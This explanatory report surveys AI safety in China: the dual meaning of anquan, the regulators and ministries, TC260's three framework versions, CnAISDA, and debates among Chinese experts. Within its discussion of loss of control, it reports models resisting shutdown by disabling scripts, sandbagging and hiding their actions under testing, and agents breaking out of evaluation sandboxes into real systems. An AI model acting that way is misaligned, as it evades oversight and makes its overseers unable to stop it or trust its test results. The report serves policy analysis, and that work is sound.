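# AI safety in China: the domestic debate, the rules, and where Chinese AI development is heading

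## What does "AI safety" mean in China, and who decides on it?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm through accidents, deliberate misuse, or systems that act beyond anyone's control. China matters to that effort because its companies build some of the world's most capable AI models. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of risks to American national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release for anyone to download. The Chinese state has regulated AI services since 2021. Its idea of safe AI overlaps with the one common in London or Washington but is broader, and part of the difference is linguistic.

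### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which concerns accidents and flaws, and security, which concerns attackers and threats to the state. The Chinese phrase for "AI safety" can therefore equally mean "AI security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity" end with the same two characters. Some translators use both English words, as the newsletter ChinAI does in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

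A Chinese regulator could describe three different kinds of chatbot failure as failures of *anquan*. If a chatbot argues for independence when asked about Taiwan, theSECURITY of the regime is at issue. If it supplies working code for breaking into a hospital's network, the problem is one of cybersecurity. If it is told to tidy up a company's servers and disables a monitoring program that is in its way, the fault is in the technical safety of the system. An American developer would worry about the hospital code and the disabled monitor, but would not class the Taiwan answer as a safety problem.

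Political content tops the list of 31 main risks in standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The top risks are violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official code of public morality, such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, examined the standards and then questioned three Chinese models. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's named some, along with state-sponsored ones. A few prompts cannot establish how often models behave like this, but the answers are consistent with the standards.

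Colville was arguing against Western observers who believe that Chinese and foreign views of AI safety are converging, but there is also evidence for convergence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how Chinese policy first concentrated on "content security", meaning control over what models say. From about 2023, experts and officials also began to discuss catastrophic risks from future systems. These newer concerns have been added to the political ones, and *anquan* covers both. When a Chinese official calls for more AI *anquan*, readers can tell which kind is meant only from the context.

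### Six other terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents that run on them. An *AI agent* is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human intervention. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in weapons development. *Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

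In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on frontier models. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, or ranked in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard.

### The Party and the internet regulator

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party has final authority, which it exercises through commissions that rank above the ministries. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* (2026), an Asia Society briefing on the planned talks between Washington and Beijing, gives the most detailed public account of these commissions. It places Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, on the security side, where he holds posts in the Party commissions for national security and for cyberspace.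 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is on the development side and helps steer state programmes in AI and semiconductors through the Central Science and Technology Commission. Asia Society's analysts believe that Xi deliberately divided responsibility for AI so that no single chain of command controls it.

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It has authority over online content, data security and algorithms, and companies must register generative AI services with it before offering them to the Chinese public. This registration, called filing (备案, *bei'an*), gives CAC control over which chatbots reach the public, a power few regulators elsewhere have.

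The China Media Project puts CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, while Asia Society puts it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, which helps to explain the confusion. All three titles appear above his December 2026 essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (roughly, "Better serving the country and benefiting the people through governance of the online ecosystem"). In it, Zhuang (2026) repeats Xi's warning that a party which fails the test of the internet will fail the test of staying in power. CAC's oversight of AI models grows out of its oversight of speech, and Zhuang writes that the regulator's field now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents.

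### Ministries that promote and ministries that restrain

Below the Party commissions, a number of ministries hold a share of the subject. The table follows Asia Society's account of their powers.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission | Economic plans, investment priorities, computing infrastructure; parent of the National Data Administration |
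| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation policy |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls and other trade tools |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and threats to the state |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime, network security, protection of critical infrastructure |
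| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks |

The planning commission and the industry ministry exist to make the economy grow, and they want AI put to use, which is the aim of the state's AI Plus initiative. The National Data Administration is pushing for this too, and on 26 November 2026 it published a draft on how data rules could encourage AI innovation. The draft would apply property rights in data to the AI field so that developers can use more data, according to a summary by the law firm Kangxin, *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

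The science ministry funds research, but it also has a role in AI safety. In 2021 it published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control, and in 2023 one of its vice ministers led the Chinese delegation to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

The commerce ministry became seriously involved only in October 2026, when it and the science ministry proposed the export controls mentioned above. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for 26 more, most of them related to AI. Exporters had to start registering at once, before the list became final. Asia Society's analysts caution that the commerce ministry has limited independence in sensitive cases, where the planning commission can step in.

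State security officials have also become more vocal about AI risks. In September 2026 their minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control these risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry had already issued a popular guide to the safe use of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early that year.

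In mid-2026, according to Asia Society, China's system had no body that could both test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and act on the result. Its analysts call this the "expertise-authority gap" and find the same gap in the United States. China's foreign ministry, for example, represents the country on AI abroad but has neither the technical staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct domestic agencies.

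### Standards and tests

Much of the technical expertise is one level down, in TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes the standards that turn broad rules into procedures. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024. The second version, a year later, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a third followed in September 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance, but it is issued under CAC's direction. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes it as CAC's way of keeping its influence without writing new binding law.

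In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety. Until then, a single group had covered AI safety along with quantum computing and other new technologies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the new group's leaders, who come from a fair sample of the bodies with a stake in AI safety. The chair directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the vice-chairs are from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre for evaluating information security, and CAICT.

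The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. In early 2026 it widened its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. It invites companies to register for its assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. It has usually published the results without naming the models, so outsiders learn something about the state of the industry but little about any one product.

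### China's answer to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, a group of well-connected Chinese scientists and policy scholars then set out to create a counterpart. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The following month, the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision at a plenary meeting, which some took as a sign of support from the top leadership. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. China still had no official institute in November 2024, when an international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco. China was not among the network's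 ten founding members, and DigiChina judged that this was at least partly because it had no institute.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025, beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies its address and several of its leading figures
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
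- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

Its best-known experts are Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has publicly championed it, although its website did not list her.

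CnAISDA's main task is to represent China in talks with foreign counterparts, and it also advises the government. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests models for dangerous abilities. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. A year later, Asia Society still described it as a network that runs no tests of its own, although several members do. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot block a model's release either, but it is a government agency, and its agreements with the leading American developers let it examine their models.

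Its tie to the Chinese state is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it. They suspect that Beijing backed it largely to gain a seat in international discussions, while its founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe. Its name includes both "safety" and "development", with safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

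### Other expert bodies

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does research and tests models, serving the capital much as a national institute would serve a country. Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could lead to human extinction. The institute was not a founding member of CnAISDA. Asia Society dates the institute to February 2025, but it probably launched in September 2024, because DigiChina was already reporting that date in the first week of February 2025.

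The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research centre that builds models and also evaluates them for severe risks. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's safety working group, so the laboratory's ideas have a direct route into national standards. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks together with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts.

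Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI. It publishes a newsletter and an annual survey of Chinese AI safety, runs a platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multinational review of the science. Concordia's reporting is detailed and often careful about what remains unclear. But its accounts of the Shanghai framework and of growing Chinese interest in frontier risks call for some caution, because it takes part in that work and wants to advance the cause.

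### The main developers

- **DeepSeek** made its name worldwide in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models.
- **Moonshot AI** makes the Kimi models, at least one of which exceeds the two-trillion-parameter mark in the draft export rules.
- **Zhipu AI**, also known as Z.ai, produces the GLM series and in May 2024 became the first Chinese company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
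- **Tencent**, owner of the messaging service WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models.
- **ByteDance**, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and set up a new safety department in 2026.

### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

In 2017 the State Council made AI a national project in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan and declared that China would take an active part in governing AI worldwide. In July 2023 regulators completed their rules for generative AI. The final text was less strict than the draft and gave development and *anquan* (safety or security) equal weight. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 convinced many people abroad that Chinese models could compete with the best, and within weeks DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and gave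 the keynote speech. *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (Zhuang, 2026) presents the speech as guidance for China's position on global AI governance.

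## What do China's leaders and regulators say could go wrong with AI?

In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference to watch both the "inherent" and the "derivative" risks of AI. Those terms come from the standards committee TC260, whose AI Safety Governance Framework sorts AI risks into these two categories and a third. The framework is the fullest official list of what could go wrong, and the list has changed a good deal over its three versions.

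### Three versions of the same list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was written partly for diplomatic purposes, to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had proposed in 2023 and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It divides risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (for example, biased algorithms, bad training data or weak points in computing infrastructure), and application risks, which arise when people use AI. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the application risks fall into four areas: networks, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

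The second version, of 15 September 2025, added derivative risks (衍生, *yansheng*, sometimes translated as "secondary"), which are the wider effects on society as AI spreads. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), gives employment and ethics as examples. In 2024 the drafters wrote vaguely that AI was transforming traditional views of employment, but a year later they predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the two passages and count nearly thirty risks in the second version. That version also includes a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and on what scale.

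TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September and keeps the three groups. The main change is that AI agents and robots now have their own headings under application risks. For agents, the framework lists stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. Robots may misread their surroundings and hurt someone, or encourage emotional dependence, and a fault in one machine may spread through a whole fleet. Wen says the change was made because what an agent does in virtual space now affects the physical world.

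The drafters list as an inherent risk that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. This puts restrictions like Washington's on chip sales in the same group as hallucinations and biased algorithms. A commentator for the Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), considers the supply clause the most notable. He also finds threats to the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity in the document, alongside the catastrophic risks that preoccupy American legislators.

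### Loss of control moves into the present

The passages on loss of control have changed most. The first two rows of the table are based on a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

| Version | What the drafters write about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Nobody can rule out that future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. |
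| 2.0 (2025) | AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it does these things. A new governance principle calls for "preventing loss of control". |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models already deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. AI also shows signs of improving itself, at a pace that people may fail to foresee or control. |

The drafters described possible future events in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 they could cite reported ones, which they set out in a separate box. They write that some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems outside. The drafters name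 no company, but the last description fits what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety test results harder to trust. These are also central worries of AI safety researchers in Britain and the United States. The box is evidence that Chinese officials follow the research closely, but it is based on "industry reports" and doesn't indicate that any Chinese body has reproduced the research.

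The danger now appears in all three groups of risk. Disobedient and deceptive models are an inherent risk. An agent that decides by itself to attack a computer system during a legitimate task is an application risk. AI that escapes human control altogether is still a derivative risk.

In the preface, the drafters discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They already see a self-accelerating trend of this kind and write that it calls for "attention and vigilance", in the official English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.) The drafters propose no limit on such research in the preface. In their general principles, they ask for work on internationally agreed norms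 for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

### Weapons and open models

The 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction in more detail than its predecessor. It warns that extremists and terrorists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles through AI systems that look up documents while they answer. It calls on developers to exclude sensitive material in these fields from training data. This would do little to prevent such access, since these systems can look up documents they were not trained on.

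They call this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. The term refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, which may happen even when the AI system does exactly what its user asks. "Loss of control" in a Chinese document therefore does not necessarily mean that an AI system has escaped human control.

According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 version was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters worried that flaws in a widely used model pass into everything that others build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train "malicious models" of their own. The only countermeasure they proposed, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread.

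In 2026 TC260 compared open and closed models and found fault with both. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy in circulation. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. TC260 expresses no preference in this passage, and that neutrality suits China, whose leading developers publish their weights. Still, the repair problem is serious, because a mistake in an open release is permanent.

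### Remedies without legal force

To guard against loss of control, the 2025 version recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The third version has an appendix on managing agents. According to OhmyNews, it says each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw its credentials when the agent is taken out of use. This version also has five grades of risk and provides for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new uses of AI under supervision with some exemption from liability.

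An emergency switch is a sensible precaution, but a box in the drafters' document describes models that disabled one. Like developers everywhere, the drafters recognise the problem but don't yet have a solution.

None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the second to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST. But Wen points out that regulators can judge companies against the third when supervising them, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

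Guidance can also become rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards for carrying it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect guidance to become rules faster in China than in the United States. They also conclude that the framework is mainly for readers in China, despite its official English translation. TC260 released the 2025 version during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later.

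The opening of the 2026 version says that development and *anquan* should have equal weight, but the same sentence calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

### From the ambassador's "wild horse" to Xi's speech

Chinese diplomats warned of runaway AI well before the first framework. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI has collected these and many similar remarks, but its selection favours the case for an international agreement and leaves out the complaint about export controls and the priority for innovation.

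Xi himself was slower to take up the subject. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to the official summary. In January 2026, at a session on future technologies in general, he warned of loss of control. His speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 was the first time he is known to have applied the phrase to AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank. She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech. In the speech, Xi said people must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

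Two months later, TC260's drafters put that passage almost phrase for phrase into the fifth principle of the 2026 framework. They also promised to look for answers to the "four questions of the age". Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) lists the four questions Xi asked in the speech, which are apparently the same ones. The first is how humans should coexist with machines that think. Much of the framework's general language therefore repeats Xi and is little evidence of what the experts believe. The box on shutdown scripts and deceived testers is better evidence, since nothing so specific appears in Xi's published remarks.

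In September, the day after the framework's release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control" when asked about American researchers' warnings of extinction, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at CAC, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (sealed test environments), evade their safety limits and attack real systems. The remarks appear in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters report. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got past a British testing sandbox in August, so the problem was not only an American one.

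In an essay published on 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and wrote that such models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. A model can do that kind of damage while fully obeying its operators. Chen concluded that China must strengthen AI *anquan* across the board. Wang could also have endorsed that conclusion, but Chen reached it out of a different fear.

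### Two meanings of "control"

Foreign specialists disagree about what the leadership means. Some think Xi and his officials now worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers never intended. Others think the leaders have broader, long-standing concerns in mind. Arcesati points out in DigiChina's forum that "controllability" (可控, *kekong*) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think Xi's speech or other signals yet show a concern with misalignment as the international safety community understands it.

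She sees one hint to the contrary in Xi's distinction between inherent and derivative risks, which suggests he may be concerned about flaws in the design of models. But TC260 also counts hallucinations, bias, leaked personal data and American export controls as inherent risks, so Xi could have had any of these in mind.

Arcesati also points to an essay that appeared in the Party's leading theoretical journal a day before the speech. Its idea of human control includes preserving human judgement and power. People can lose these gradually by leaving more and more decisions to AI systems that work as intended. The 2025 framework similarly warns that relying on AI could erode people's capacity to learn and create for themselves.

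Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gives more weight to the change in Xi's speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list with other topics. This time it was prominent, and Xi had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Her explanation is that the dangers of the most powerful models seemed remote to Beijing while Chinese models lagged behind, and seem closer now that the gap has narrowed. She also says that a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to engage with others' concerns, and leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

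Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, reads the speech and the initiatives published around it as an appeal to developing countries that have no frontier AI developers of their own. Such an appeal would be useful to Beijing whether or not its leaders were worried about rogue AI.

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Judging by the 2026 framework, he is probably right about the experts, but it is less certain that this holds for the politicians who decide what to do with their advice. Reuters summarises Chinese policymakers as treating AI as a powerful technology whose risks the state can contain through standards and oversight.

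The two readings are compatible. Sheehan and Singer write of the fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. A ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power has its own reasons to worry about AI that ignores instructions. There is now strong evidence that TC260's specialists are really concerned about misalignment, because the example of a model disabling a shutdown script has no obvious connection with censorship or trade. Xi's words fit either reading.

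### Money, rules and enforcement

Actions would be better evidence of the leadership's intentions than speeches. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Large, lasting budgets for research into detecting deception in models, or keeping them interruptible, would suggest the former. China's own safety institute, CnAISDA, had no visible budget in mid-2025.

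China's binding rules have so far mostly served other purposes. Sheehan and Singer say the main aim has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would not settle the matter either. They restrict what leaves the country, which makes sense as a response to losing valuable technology, but they would do nothing about a model that escaped its operators' control inside China. Arcesati noted this ambiguity in July, when such controls were still a rumour.

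China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Guidelines issued in May 2026 already list "operational loss of control" as a risk, but the final standard will be a better test of which reading is right. If it requires developers to check whether an agent resists shutdown or deceives its testers, the concern with misalignment will have legal force. The wider reading will look stronger if the standard deals mainly with content, data and user identity.

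The effect of China's AI rules will depend more on enforcement than on their wording. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who translated China's 2025 national standard for generative AI, doubt in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) that the standard's stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Companies have begun to adopt the official vocabulary voluntarily. In December 2026, DeepSeek named loss of control as one of four main risks in its policy (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Because such policies are voluntary, they show what companies are prepared to promise but are little evidence of what the state would require.

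The clearest sign would be a regulator holding back a leading Chinese model from release in China because it had deceived its testers or broken out of a sandbox, even though its answers about Taiwan were politically acceptable. Neither censorship nor trade policy would explain such a decision, which would delay a national champion and cost it money.

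## What do Chinese researchers and commentators disagree about?

Chinese researchers and commentators disagree about which AI risks to address first and why Americans warn about them, but hardly any claim that the technology is harmless. Some experts want to prepare for catastrophe now, while others would deal with fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks first. Security officials and companies worry about falling behind, and many commentators believe that American warnings are really meant to keep America ahead. The same person often holds two or three of these views.

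### Preparing for catastrophe

Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance warned the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. His reasoning appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The report argues that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that a superintelligence, an AI system that equals or far exceeds the best humans in most important fields, would stay controllable, and that even developers who do not aim for one might quickly build it with systems that keep improving themselves.

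In May 2024 three prominent figures at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists in a *Science* article that listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI. Because it was a joint article, it gives little evidence of where they disagree. Xue and Zhang also contributed to Zeng's report, which carries a notice that it represents no individual's position.

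Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has publicly changed his mind about AI, or at least his emphasis. According to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote hopefully in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" but admitted that nobody knew whether it would produce angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. They worried about models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that escapes control. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4.

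By mid-2025 Huang instead favored building stronger defenses over weakening AI itself, which he compared to blunting a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for investing as much in managing AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubts this will happen. His own academy has not done much safety research. He expects AGI in about 2045, which would leave time to build those defenses.

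Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes what he calls the AI-45° Law. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress should follow a line at 45 degrees, so that neither runs ahead. To get there, he and his co-authors arrange safety techniques on a ladder with three levels:

- approximate alignment, in which developers train a model on examples of good behaviour
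- intervention, in which people can inspect and correct what the model is doing
- reflection, in which the model examines its own actions against human values

The ladder is more a research agenda than a plan, because some of its rungs are goals that nobody has reached. The law also has no common unit for measuring safety and capability, so nobody can tell whether a laboratory is on the line. But Zhou has backed it with resources, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

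Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further than either scientist. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in its newsletter AI Safety in China in late 2025, he cites warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

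Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, worries that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if no AI goes rogue. She warns that they can strip the safety training from a model and use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

All these experts favour preparation, but they disagree about how to treat AI progress. Huang would let it continue with better defences in place, Zhou Bowen would tie it to progress in safety, and Zhou Hui would give the state the power to stop it.

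### Present harms first

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped to found AI research in China in the 1970s. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and had in mind biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time he dismissed the danger that people might use AI to make weapons. Chinese officials now take that danger seriously.

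Zhang would address deliberate misuse through the law and accidents through testing and supervision. He doubts that people can ever completely control AI, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security technology for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress present dangers.

A more confident version of this view is that the state can contain whatever goes wrong. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report first published in The New York Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. A summary of the same report, NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, points to the pandemic, when the government locked down entire cities and tracked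 millions of people. Such methods would work only if officials noticed the problem in time and could reach the machines involved. Officials could not switch off copies of a Chinese open-weight model running in other countries.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes the difference in priorities to different forecasts. Leading American companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement and think runaway acceleration may be close. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power, are progressing more slowly, and believe the critical moment is far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and focus on supply chains and AI adoption.

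If Chan is right, evidence could change Chinese priorities without a change in values. He sees early signs of this in the official reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, and to the breakouts of American models. He also mentions that an American security company used AI to build a tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users.

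### The danger of falling behind

State Security Minister Chen Yixin argued in his September 2026 essay that falling behind in AI poses risks to China's national security. According to a Newsweek report summarised by the Bulgarian site Vesti, this was the first public account of those risks. Chen listed six. The first was to the security of the regime, which hostile forces could threaten by using models outside Chinese control to spread false messages. The others were attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to social governance, and the use of AI in war.

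Most of these are worse for a country with weaker models. An adversary with a better model can find the flaws in a power grid before its defenders do, and export restrictions hurt most when a country has no domestic substitute. Chinese companies share the concern for commercial reasons and, according to Chan, are trying to speed up. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

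Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, makes a counterargument, though he directs it at Washington. In Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Global Times, he warns that a winner-takes-all approach makes common rules harder to build and leaves the major powers without basic safeguards. The same is true if China wins the race. A lead would help protect China against foreign hackers, but not against a Chinese model its own developers could not control.

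### The answers to Amodei

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". He supported continued controls on chip exports to China and tougher action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also wanted to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development. Chinese readers saw the essay as both a safety proposal and a plan to stay ahead of China.

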